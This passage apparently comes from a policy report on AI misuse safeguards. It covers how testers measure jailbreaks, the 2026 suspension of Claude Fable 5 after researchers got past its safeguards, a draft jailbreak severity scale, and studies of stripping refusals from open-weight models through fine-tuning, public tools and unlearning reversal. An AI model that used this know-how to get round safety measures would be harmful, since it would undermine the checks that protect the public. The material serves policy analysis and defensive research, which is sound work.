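The quality of the answers matters because some jailbreaks make a model less competent. *Constitutional Classifiers++* tested two attacks on Claude Opus 4 that cut its score on a hard science test from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other. Counting breaches would treat the two attacks as equal, even though the second left the attacker with a much more capable assistant. The paper warns that attackers could probably find methods that reduce the model's performance less.

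A regulator could measure detection by having testers attack the live product and timing how long the company takes to respond. The company would have to agree to the tests in advance, or the law would have to authorise them, but the staff who monitor accounts wouldn't know when they were happening.

Reports of time to breach should also include the rate of false alarms, because of the trade-off described earlier. Anthropic adjusts the balance through a "safety margin" of harmless and low-risk requests that it blocks as a precaution. The overall rate of false alarms can be misleading. If a classifier blocks 0.05% of all requests, few users will notice, but it may be blocking a large share of the requests that biologists or security researchers make.

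### Rising costs and repeated breaches

Optimists can point out that the best-defended systems have become harder to attack. The UK institute's fortyfold difference is the clearest evidence of this, and four outside teams also failed to find a qualifying jailbreak for Astra. Strong classifiers have also become much cheaper to run, so developers have less reason to leave them out.

But these gains don't show that hosted models in general are secure. They are greatest in biology and at companies that have invested heavily, and even there an attack takes little time by the standards of a serious plot. Seven hours is one working day for one expert, which a funded group could easily pay for. The figure is more reassuring about novices, unless someone gives them a finished jailbreak.

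The pessimistic case rests on the UK AI Security Institute's record of breaking every system it had tested. Davies said that whenever defenders had improved, his team had developed more sophisticated attacks, and that the field was "a long way from cracking it". OpenAI thinks universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model built with current methods. In February 2026 the institute announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If such attacks become easy to run, the number of expert hours needed to break a system will no longer be a good measure of its safety.

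This record shows that skilled testers can get past the safeguards, but it does not show that ordinary criminals do or that a breach lasts. The institute often works with the developers and has access that attackers lack. According to Burges Salmon, the institute's tests of OpenAI's biological safeguards included versions of the models without safeguards. Its testers also report what they find so the company can fix it, while a criminal would keep it secret.

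Both sides can therefore accept all the published results and still disagree about the 2% and the three days in the worked example. A long time to breach makes it more plausible that only a small share of attackers succeed, but it doesn't establish what that share is. There is even less public evidence about detection.

The institute thinks strong safeguards on the leading models can help maintain the adaptation buffer described earlier, though it doesn't expect safeguards to prevent all misuse.

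## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 over a jailbreak

If skilled testers can jailbreak every leading model, a government needs a way to tell which jailbreaks are emergencies. The US government had no published standard for this in June 2026, when it learned that researchers had got past the safeguards on Claude Fable 5. It issued an export control order, and Anthropic took the model off the market worldwide three days after releasing it.

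### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a less restricted version for vetted cyber defenders. Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Amazon security researchers reportedly found a way past Fable 5's safeguards later that week. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the findings to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells it computing power, but also competes with it.

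About a day later, at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign national use either model. Fortune (2026) reported that the requirement covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

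On 26 June the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 again to a limited group, which *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts at roughly 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The order was poorly suited to addressing a jailbreak. The licence requirement covered only foreigners, though an American criminal could have used the technique just as easily. A weakness in Fable 5's safeguards also doesn't explain why the defenders using Mythos 5 lost access, since Anthropic had deliberately given them a version with fewer safeguards. One possible explanation, mentioned in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026), is that officials were reportedly also worried that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. That account has a single source, and Anthropic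 says nobody raised the issue with the company.

### What Amazon's researchers found

According to Anthropic, the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how much this mattered.

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, has given the fullest public account of the government's side, which Rozenshtein (2026) summarises in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and issued the order reluctantly, as a last resort, after Anthropic refused.

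Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, doesn't mention such a request. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. In a demonstration that the company reviewed, the technique turned up a few minor, previously known flaws, which Anthropic said other public models could find without a jailbreak.

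By 30 June the company had tested this more fully. It reported that many less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon research and disputes that it was a jailbreak. By her account, quoted in Willison (2026), the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code they had planted flaws in. Fable 5 refused a direct request for a security review, and the researchers then got their results through a manual, multi-step process. Moussouris considers what the model did ordinary repair work. Her account gives some outside support to Anthropic's claim that the work was routine, but the comparison with weaker models is Anthropic's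 own.

The exploit code is the hardest part for Anthropic to explain. In July the company published the four categories it uses for cyber requests. It tries to block prohibited uses, such as ransomware, and high-risk uses, such as writing exploits, which security professionals also do. It allows much low-risk work, including finding flaws that other tools can already find, and doesn't aim to block benign work such as debugging. As a precaution, its classifiers also block some low-risk and benign requests, and Anthropic says the Amazon technique got the model to answer only requests of this kind. That explanation fits the flaws Fable 5 found but fits the exploit code less well, because Anthropic itself classes exploit writing as high-risk. Its defence therefore depends mostly on its claim that other models could do the same.

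### The repair and its cost

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in the Amazon report, and says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, Anthropic says, the model may give information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. The 99% figure applies to one technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would handle variations.

The classifier also stops more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic didn't say how many more. Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8. Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* criticizes the new guardrails for interrupting defensive work and leaving defenders with weaker models. This disruption is harder to justify because, in Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws as Fable 5. If those tests are right, blocking Fable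 5 from finding them did little to hinder attackers.

Anthropic also reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tried both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic's account is accurate, the department's own testers thought highly of the safeguards in place when the department issued its order. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* states that CAISI verified the 99% figure, but that claim does not appear in Anthropic's announcement.

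Anthropic is therefore the only source for the results from weaker models, the 99% figure, CAISI's opinion, and how little evidence the government showed the company. Commerce has not published any reasoning that would let others check these claims against the government's evidence.

### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce based the order on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main law behind its controls on technology with both civilian and military uses. The department usually has to consult the public before it makes a new rule, but it can avoid that delay by sending a company an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that certain transactions now need a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to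 particular Chinese customers. The article calls the breadth of the Anthropic order, which applied to foreigners everywhere, unprecedented.

Commerce didn't publish the letter, but Bloomberg did on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions the letter cites. One is a regulation on military-intelligence uses by users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China. Commerce applied it to all foreign nationals and didn't say which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The other provision lets the government put interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

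Both provisions cover only exports. Sending controlled technology abroad is an export, and so is releasing it to a foreigner inside the United States, which the rules treat as an export to that person's home country. A hosted model is difficult to fit into either category because the user never receives the model. Rozenshtein separates three things the department might have been trying to control:

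- **The weights** are the clearest case, since they are the technology itself. But they never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would affect only the company's foreign employees, who may include people it needs to repair the safeguards.
- **The answers** might count as technology if they contain information necessary to develop or use something the rules already control, such as software for cyber attacks. The letter, however, named the two models and no particular kind of answer.
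- **Access to the running model** is the broadest possibility and the most doubtful. Export controls haven't traditionally covered foreigners' use of American online software, and in January the House passed a bill to extend them to remote access.

Harvard Law Review finds the argument about access a considerable stretch. Commerce itself explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release. The department could reply that foreign users might collect enough of the model's answers to train a copy, so that access gradually gives the technology away. The review compares this with ordinary software. A skilled person can reconstruct something like a finished program's source code, but the rules still don't treat giving that program to a foreigner inside the country as an export.

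The strength of the safeguards also matters to the legal case. If Fable 5's classifiers reliably stop dangerous answers, Commerce has little reason to cut off foreigners who get only harmless ones. Rozenshtein concludes that Commerce would have to show that the safeguards were inadequate to justify a ban on all foreign access, and their adequacy was in dispute.

The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable 5, sued on 23 June and asked a federal judge to cancel the order. Legion argued that no law gave the government the power to issue it. The company also relied on the "major questions" doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorise any power of great economic or political importance. The government lifted the controls a week later, which left the court with less reason to rule on whether using a hosted model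 is an export.

### OpenAI's staggered release

The government also limited the release of OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, but did so by request. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* describes concerns from the two White House offices responsible for cyber security and for science policy. The administration wanted a small preview in which it would approve customers case by case. On 26 June OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to around 20 approved organisations. Holmberg's (2026) *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* reported that OpenAI had scheduled the public launch for 9 July.

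The Fable 5 order probably wasn't the only reason the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. A source told Axios that OpenAI had been discussing the release with the administration since before Anthropic withdrew its models (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). No jailbreak of GPT-5.6 is known to have prompted the request, so officials seem to have been reacting to what the model could do.

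OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that when the limits ended in July, a White House official disputed that the government had given OpenAI a "green light", saying that no such permission is necessary. That is legally correct, since the June executive order disclaims mandatory licensing. But OpenAI had just seen a rival lose two products overnight, so it had good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion.

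### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic argued that the dispute had been hard to settle partly because companies and governments had no common way to describe how severe a jailbreak is. It said it was drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for cyber defenders, and it published an early version in July.

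This is the draft scale from the previous section, which Anthropic calls the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. Its five levels are informational (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4). The sum of a jailbreak's scores on four axes determines its level.

| Axis | What gets a low score | What gets a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools and models can do the same | Output at the level of an expert, or a large time saving for experts, with severe consequences |
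| Breadth | The technique works on a single software flaw | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning it into an attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted researcher is keeping it secret | It is already public |

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives a standard exercise from common security tutorials as an example of CJS-0, the bottom of the scale, and a prompt anyone can find online that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack as an example of CJS-4, the top.

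Anthropic's Log4Shell example shows how the axes combine. A jailbreak that got a model to find this software flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have scored high for capability gain. If the technique found only this flaw, it would have scored zero for breadth, lowering the total. Assessors could still have raised the final level, because the draft allows this when even a narrow technique finds a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software.

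Today the same output is a CJS-0, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. The assessment ends if the capability gain is zero, even when the technique is public and works on the first try.

The scale would probably not have settled the argument over Fable 5. On Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from weaker models, which makes it a CJS-0. If Sacks was right about a cyber weapon, the capability gain was high. But a common scale would have narrowed the argument to how much capability the jailbreak added, which testers can measure by giving the same tasks to other widely available models and comparing the results.

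The result would also depend on when the test was done. If a rival released a model as capable as Mythos 5 with weak safeguards, the score for a jailbreak that unlocked the same abilities in Fable 5 would fall towards CJS-0, even though attackers as a group would be more dangerous. A low score therefore means that fixing the jailbreak would achieve little, not that the capability is safe for everyone to have.

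Resilient Cyber draws lessons from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which has rated software flaws from 0 to 10 for nearly two decades and which Anthropic cites as a model. Security teams used those scores to decide what to fix first, but the scores don't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether an attacker can reach the affected computer. The US cyber security agency has since stopped using the scores to set repair deadlines for federal agencies. The jailbreak scale has a similar gap because none of its four axes covers what the model is connected to. The same jailbreak matters far more in a model that can act on a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot.

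The article also questions whether companies should run a scale that rates their own models. It favours an independent body such as OWASP, a non-profit security organisation that is developing a broader scoring system for AI flaws. The article's author is a founding member of that project, as are people from Anthropic, Google and several government agencies, so the two efforts could merge. As of late November 2026, Anthropic still called its scale an early draft, and no government or other developer was publicly known to have adopted it.

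### What should justify withdrawing a model

Anthropic said that applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". This is probably right if the standard is that any narrow jailbreak justifies a recall. Anthropic says every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so a government that enforced this standard consistently would have to withdraw every leading model. A rule that allowed recalls only for universal jailbreaks, which are much more serious, would not have applied to Fable 5 in June. According to Anthropic, no tester had found a universal jailbreak in Fable 5 by 30 June 2026, although the UK AI Security Institute had found one in every system it had tested by December 2025.

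But the government may have had a narrower standard in mind, under which a small jailbreak is alarming only if the underlying model is far more dangerous than anything else on the market. Anthropic describes Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model. In June such a standard would have covered few other products, though it would cover more as rivals caught up. Commerce never stated its standard, so nobody can tell whether Anthropic's objection applies to it.

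The precautionary answer is that officials can't wait for proof, because no government can take back a dangerous capability once it has spread. By the time anyone shows that a model offers something new, it may be too late to act. Hoefer makes this case, although he doesn't fully endorse it. On 12 June officials had a report about one technique and no way of knowing whether it would lead to a broader one. Suspending a hosted model is also reversible, unlike a successful attack on a power grid.

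That is a good argument for a short suspension while somebody checks the claim. It is a weaker defence of what happened, because the suspension also did harm. Vetted defenders went without Mythos 5 for two weeks, and Legion told the court that losing Fable 5 was making its business less viable. If Anthropic's tests are right, attackers could still get everything they lost from Kimi K2.7, which the order to Anthropic didn't affect.

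Hoefer thinks the dispute depends on a choice of trigger, much like the choice between a marginal-risk rule and a capability rule. He expects agencies to gradually move towards a capability trigger because it is easier to administer. They would only have to find that a model has the capability, while judging marginal risk requires up-to-date knowledge of what every other model can do.

Rasser wants to give officials more choices than leaving a model alone or shutting it down. He proposes a new agency, established by law, that would match its response to the finding:

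| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Narrow jailbreak | A patch and monitoring |
| Moderate help with misuse | Deployment under conditions, with narrower access and more logging |
| High-risk capability with safeguards that people can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access and compulsory fixes |
| Acute threat to national security | An emergency order and a classified review |

The agency would have 72 hours to check a credible report of an acute threat and could then impose a temporary order. It would have to give its reasons in writing within 30 days, and orders would lapse if it missed its deadlines. Rasser argues that 72 hours is enough to check one specific claim if the agency tested the model before release, although developers take months to test their own models. CAISI would supply the technical expertise. It has carried out more than 40 evaluations but has only about 30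 staff.

The third row needs a stricter definition. Read literally, it could keep every leading hosted model with a dangerous capability under restriction, because someone can probably bypass the safeguards on any of them with enough effort. A law would have to set the minimum effort a bypass must require, using measures such as the time testers need to get past the safeguards.

The process is less disputed than the threshold. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. Senator Mark Warner told CyberScoop that restrictions on exporting frontier models may sometimes be justified, but called for clear rules and consistent standards. He also asked whether hostility towards Anthropic had influenced the order, a question that published findings would have helped to answer. Earlier in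 the year, the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk after a dispute over how the military could use its models.

A reasonable standard would let officials suspend a model in an emergency on credible evidence. To keep the suspension in place, they would have to show that the jailbreak gives attackers something they can't easily get elsewhere, and that the company can't fix it before attackers are likely to use it. On the public evidence, the Amazon finding would have failed the first test. If it had passed, the second would have depended on how fast Anthropic could deploy a working classifier, and Fable 5 could have returned as soon as independent testers confirmed the fix.

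## Whether safeguards can survive the release of weights

Customers never held Claude Fable 5's weights, so the US government could get the model off the market within hours. A model whose weights have been published cannot be withdrawn this way, so any lasting protection must already be in the weights and must withstand attempts to remove it.

The worked example assumed that 95% of attackers could strip an open model's safeguards or find a copy without them. That looks realistic for safeguards that train a model to refuse requests. It may be too pessimistic when the model never learned the harmful knowledge, although the evidence comes from small models.

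### How easily refusals come off

In May 2026 the Financial Times used a publicly available tool to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered model answered questions about a poison that the original had refused to discuss. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 also wrote code to steal credit card details, according to *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, The Irish Times' republication of the report. The test did not show how much these answers would help a criminal.

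Casper and colleagues cite studies going back to 2023 in which a few dozen steps of fine-tuning undid a model's safety training. (A step is one adjustment of the weights, made after the model processes a batch of examples.) Doing this now takes less skill. Noam Schwartz, whose company Alice worked with the Financial Times on its tests, told NPR that this used to be a job for a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory, and that anyone with internet access and a $400 laptop can now do it. Alice tests models for AI developers, so he has a commercial reason to stress the danger, but the newspaper removed a model's safeguards in ten minutes, which supports his claim.

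Altered copies have also multiplied. NPR's report, which WXXI News carried, cites over 6,000 models altered with one popular method on a single sharing site, up from about 600 in 2024. Casper, in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk from late 2025, put the number at some 7,000, but he searched for two labels instead of one, so NPR's lower figure doesn't show a decline. The developer of the tool that the Financial Times used says people have made more than 3,500 altered models with it and downloaded them 13 million times. He also says he stripped the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. These are his own figures, and a download count doesn't show how many people use the models or what for.

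Most of these models had no special protection against tampering. Models with added defences hold up little better. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 open models in nine ways, with 40 trials of each attack. Five of the models were versions of Llama 3 to which other researchers had added defences. The team scored the altered models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more harmful answers. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, because a model that has lost its competence is of little use to an attacker. Every model, including the five with added defences, had a harmfulness score above 0.74 after at least one of the attacks.

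### Refusing and not knowing

Removing a model's refusals gives an attacker only the capabilities the model already has. If the developer kept a subject out of the training data, a copy without refusals will answer questions about it incorrectly. To make the copy useful on that subject, the attacker has to train it further on suitable texts.

Filtering training data also works better for one kind of protection than the other. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tested models that other researchers had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. These models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones, whereas filtering out specialist biology worked well. They suspect this is because scientific facts are precise and come from a small share of the training documents. A tendency to be rude, or to comply with any request, requires no particular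 facts, so removing documents doesn't prevent it.

Developers can't make refusals durable by filtering training data, but removing the refusals matters less if the model lacks the dangerous knowledge.

### Defences added after training

One approach is to train a finished model to resist tampering. The developer repeatedly simulates an attack during training and adjusts the weights so that the attack makes less progress. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced one such method, TAR, to protect both refusals and restrictions on weapons knowledge. The paper presented TAR as the first method to hold up under the paper's own rigorous red-teaming.

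Later tests did not confirm this. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison because it was expensive and delicate to run. They cite two studies, led by Xiangyu Qi and Zora Che, which found that TAR resisted fine-tuning attacks poorly, made the model's writing less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities. One of the five defended models in *TamperBench* used TAR, and it failed too. Hossain and colleagues tested the version TAR's inventors had released, so a faulty copy can't explain the failure.

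TAR's record is typical. Casper and colleagues observe that papers proposing a defence often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best last only several hundred steps. A defence can withstand the attack its inventors trained it on but fail against a slightly different one, and inventors have less reason than outsiders to keep looking for an attack that works.

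Another approach is unlearning, in which the developer tries to remove a finished model's knowledge of a subject, for instance by pushing its internal activity towards random values whenever the subject comes up. The model then does much worse on questions about the subject, but Tse and colleagues describe unlearning techniques as hiding hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. Researchers have broken leading methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten examples unrelated to the hidden subject. Those examples could hardly have taught the model the subject, so the knowledge must still have been there.

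### Keeping the knowledge out

Filtering removes harmful documents from the training data before the model can learn from them. O'Brien and colleagues, who included researchers from the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. To filter the data, they searched the documents for terms associated with biological threats. In the stricter version, they removed every flagged document, or between 8% and 9% of the total. In a milder version, they used a classifier to check some of the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

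The researchers then tested the models on biology questions that experts had written as harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. In the format hardest to answer by guessing, the filtered models scored no better than chance. They showed no loss of ability in other subjects.

O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on scientific text about the missing subject for 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The filtered models were still substantially resistant, withstanding over ten times as much fine-tuning as models with the best defences added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles didn't restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid one of the other defences.

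This is the strongest published result of its kind, but the attack was small compared with the original training:

305 million ÷ 550 billion ≈ 0.06%

Each token takes roughly the same computing power in the attack as in training, so the attack also used about 0.06% of the computing power that training did. Under the EU guidelines described earlier, a person who alters a model becomes a new provider only when the changes use about a third of the original computing power, some 600 times what the attack used. O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. Anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run several thousand at little extra cost.

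They think good training material may be harder to get than computing power. Their biology questions and texts came from a larger collection that cost over $200,000 to create, and they suggest an attacker's material could cost tens of thousands of dollars. Truly dangerous material could also require rarer expertise. These obstacles would stop many people, but not necessarily a well-funded group. Nobody knows how much material an attacker would need, or how good it would have to be.

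Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents, because a dangerous sentence can appear in an otherwise useful document. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. The largest filtered model scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions.

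By Rathi and Radford's measure, fine-grained filtering of the training data slowed the largest model's learning of medicine 7,000-fold, so an unfiltered model could reach the same level with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents slowed it only about 30-fold. Neither figure measures how much training an attack would take, because an attacker can train the model directly on medical texts. In a test of that approach, the finely filtered model needed 13 times as many tokens as a model with unlearning to catch up with an unfiltered one. They also found that larger models needed less fine-tuning in proportion to their original training, which is a bad sign for the much larger models that worry regulators.

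### The newest results

Casper and colleagues suggested that defences might last longer if developers applied them during pre-training. Glarou and Jaggi tested this in *DETER* (2026). They filtered medical documents out of the training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they used some of these documents in one step that adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting medical text.

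Their largest model had about 1 billion weights. After filtering alone, training on about 100,000 tokens of medical papers was enough for it to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. With the added suppression, it needed 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many. For their smallest model, the suppression only tripled the number of tokens needed.

That trend is less reassuring than it looks, because the number of tokens an attacker needed rose only about fivefold from the smallest model to the largest, while the training data grew about ninefold. The attack on the largest model took only about 0.01% as many tokens as its original training. By the end of a longer attack, the suppressed model had also lost its advantage on medical questions over a model with fine-grained filtering.

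| Study | Largest model, in weights | Defence | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | 8 billion, for the defended models | Five defences added after pre-training | Nine kinds, with 40 trials each | Every model failed against at least one |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Removing whole documents | 10,000 steps, 305 million tokens | Substantial resistance throughout |
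| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Removing words and phrases | Fine-tuning until the model matched an unfiltered one | 13 times as many tokens as after unlearning |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | Removing documents, plus suppression during pre-training | Fine-tuning until the model matched an unfiltered one | 2.09 million tokens, 20 times as many as after filtering alone |

All three pre-training studies used harmless substitutes for dangerous knowledge. This was sensible, since nobody should publish a model trained to build weapons as a comparison, but it means no public experiment has measured how hard it is to restore a real weapons capability.

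### When the user supplies the missing facts

A model can use a fact in its prompt even if that fact was filtered out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions, and their filtered models did well when each question came with the summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer. A model connected to a search engine could find such papers itself.

O'Brien and colleagues could stop filtered models from using supplied papers by adding circuit breaking, a form of training that disrupts a model's internal activity when a forbidden subject comes up. These models did badly on the questions even when the text they were given contained the answer. But every defence failed when the researchers combined fine-tuning with the supplied papers, and an attacker who holds the weights can do both.

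Filtering can still help, because someone who has to supply the right paper must first find it and recognise that it matters, and a beginner may not be able to do either. Human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, and Casper and colleagues think the same may apply to models, though they know of no direct test of this in large models. If they are right, a filtered model with a search engine would still be less help than an unfiltered one.

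Another worry is that a model that has never seen dangerous material won't recognise a dangerous request. Kawin Ethayarajh, who teaches applied AI at the University of Chicago, told the Financial Times that filtering could make models "naive". Rathi and Radford's results partly address this. They trained their models to refuse medical questions, and the finely filtered model refused about twice as many as the unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. The model with whole documents removed did much worse and often refused ordinary questions too. A model's ability to refuse matters mainly in copies nobody has tampered with, since an attacker would strip the refusals however well the model had learned them.

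### Which defences are ready to use

The UK AI Security Institute's technical staff have rated the available techniques for managing open-weight risk, and describe the ratings as best guesses. They rate curating the training data and full-access audits among the most important. Curating the data reduces the risk, and the audits, in which testers can alter the weights, measure the risk that remains. The institute is much less positive about tamper-resistant fine-tuning, which it says attackers can undo with just dozens of training examples.

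An audit is easier to require today than data filtering, because it doesn't depend on a defence working. OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss shows that a developer can carry one out before release. Filtering is promising, but not every developer can yet apply it with predictable results. Casper and colleagues report that one implementation was ineffective when OpenAI tried it on gpt-oss. They suspect that the details of the method matter a great deal, and point out that developers rarely disclose how much data they removed or how much they spent removing it.

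Several of the 16 open technical problems they list bear directly on regulation. Researchers don't know how filtering scales to larger models and other languages, whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data, or which attacks a test must include to estimate the worst case. They also don't know whether models can be made tamper-resistant enough to be a meaningful barrier to misuse.

Casper and colleagues also checked the documentation of ten widely downloaded text model families from 2025. Six mentioned curating data for safety, some in only a few sentences. None mentioned training for tamper resistance, and only gpt-oss came with published tampering tests. Developers may have done more than they documented, but regulators can't give them credit for undocumented work.

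Developers also differ in what they filter. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and sensitive personal data, and leaves filters tailored to individual harms for future training. Filtering is more common for specialised biological models, and *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) calls it the safeguard of choice in that field. The developers of Evo 2, a genome model, excluded data from viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins. Because these models have a narrow purpose, developers can more easily decide which data they don't need.

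### Why cyber security is harder

The successful language-model experiments described here all concern biology or medicine. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. It also depends on separating dangerous material from useful material, which is difficult in cyber security because finding a flaw to exploit it takes much the same skill as finding it to fix it. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question.

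The medical experiments suggest how much useful ability a model might lose. When Glarou and Jaggi filtered medicine out of their largest model, its error measure rose by 0.44 on biology questions, the nearest subject they wanted to keep, but by only 0.03 on general questions. Adding suppression raised these figures to 0.59 and 0.16. If they had been removing hacking skills, the nearest subject would have been programming, one of the most valuable things a model can do.

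A developer could still remove the most obviously dangerous text, such as working attack code and detailed accounts of past break-ins. That might make the model less familiar with known methods. But a model that understands what a program should do may be able to work out how to make it do something else, and no filter can remove that understanding without making the model a worse programmer. An attacker can also give the model public reports of newly discovered flaws.

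A filter that worked would also hinder defenders. Hugging Face turned to open models to investigate the July 2026 break-in after closed models refused to help, and a model with no knowledge of attacks might have been little use.

Filtering for cyber may still be possible, but regulators have no experimental basis for assuming that an open model's cyber capability will stay suppressed. They should therefore judge such a model by what it can do after tampering.

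### What standard a regulator could set

A regulator could already require tampering tests before a developer publishes the weights of a highly capable model. The rule should specify several kinds of attack, because a defence that survives one may fail against another. Outside testers should choose some of the attacks after the developer has finished the model. At least one test should combine fine-tuning with access to search or supplied documents, because that combination defeated every defence O'Brien and colleagues tried. The developer would report what the altered model could do, and the regulator would compare that with its capability limit.

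The rule should state the attacker's budget in money, working time and expertise, because a number of training steps or tokens means little by itself. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted 305 million tokens, while Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model gave way after about 100,000. If a rule had required models to withstand 1 million tokens, the first would have passed and the second would have failed, even though both had the same basic defence. The models differed in size and were tested differently. O'Brien and colleagues asked about specialist facts, whereas Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted medical papers, which may improve partly because the model picks up their style and vocabulary.

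For biology, there is also a reasonable case for requiring developers to filter training data or explain why they haven't. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, filtering took few resources and did no measurable harm to other abilities. Developers should have to disclose what they removed, how they found it and how the model performed afterwards. Those that filter would still need to pass the tampering tests.

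A regulator could also set a modest, achievable standard for accidents by requiring that dangerous knowledge a developer claims to have removed does not return when an honest customer fine-tunes the model for ordinary work. In the one test O'Brien and colleagues ran, the filtered models met this standard and the models that relied on circuit breaking failed it. The standard would be harder to meet for refusals, because harmless fine-tuning can weaken them.

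Regulators can't yet defend any particular level of tamper resistance as enough to make a dangerous model safe to publish. Casper and colleagues estimate that even an attack of several thousand steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. If a new defence made that attack 100 times more expensive, the computing would still cost only a few thousand dollars. The novice in Clymer and colleagues' safety case has up to $30,000 to spend, and an open model would also have to withstand far better-funded attackers, any of whom could share the result. Suitable training material might raise the total cost considerably, but nobody has measured by how much, so a regulator could only guess at the total.

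## How much risk an open release adds

The worked example assumed that existing open models already supplied 80% of the help attackers would get from a new one. Nobody has measured that share for a real model. Developers and government institutes can measure whether a new model does better than its rivals on dangerous tasks. The results indicate whether attackers would get a better tool, but not how many more attacks would follow.

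### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

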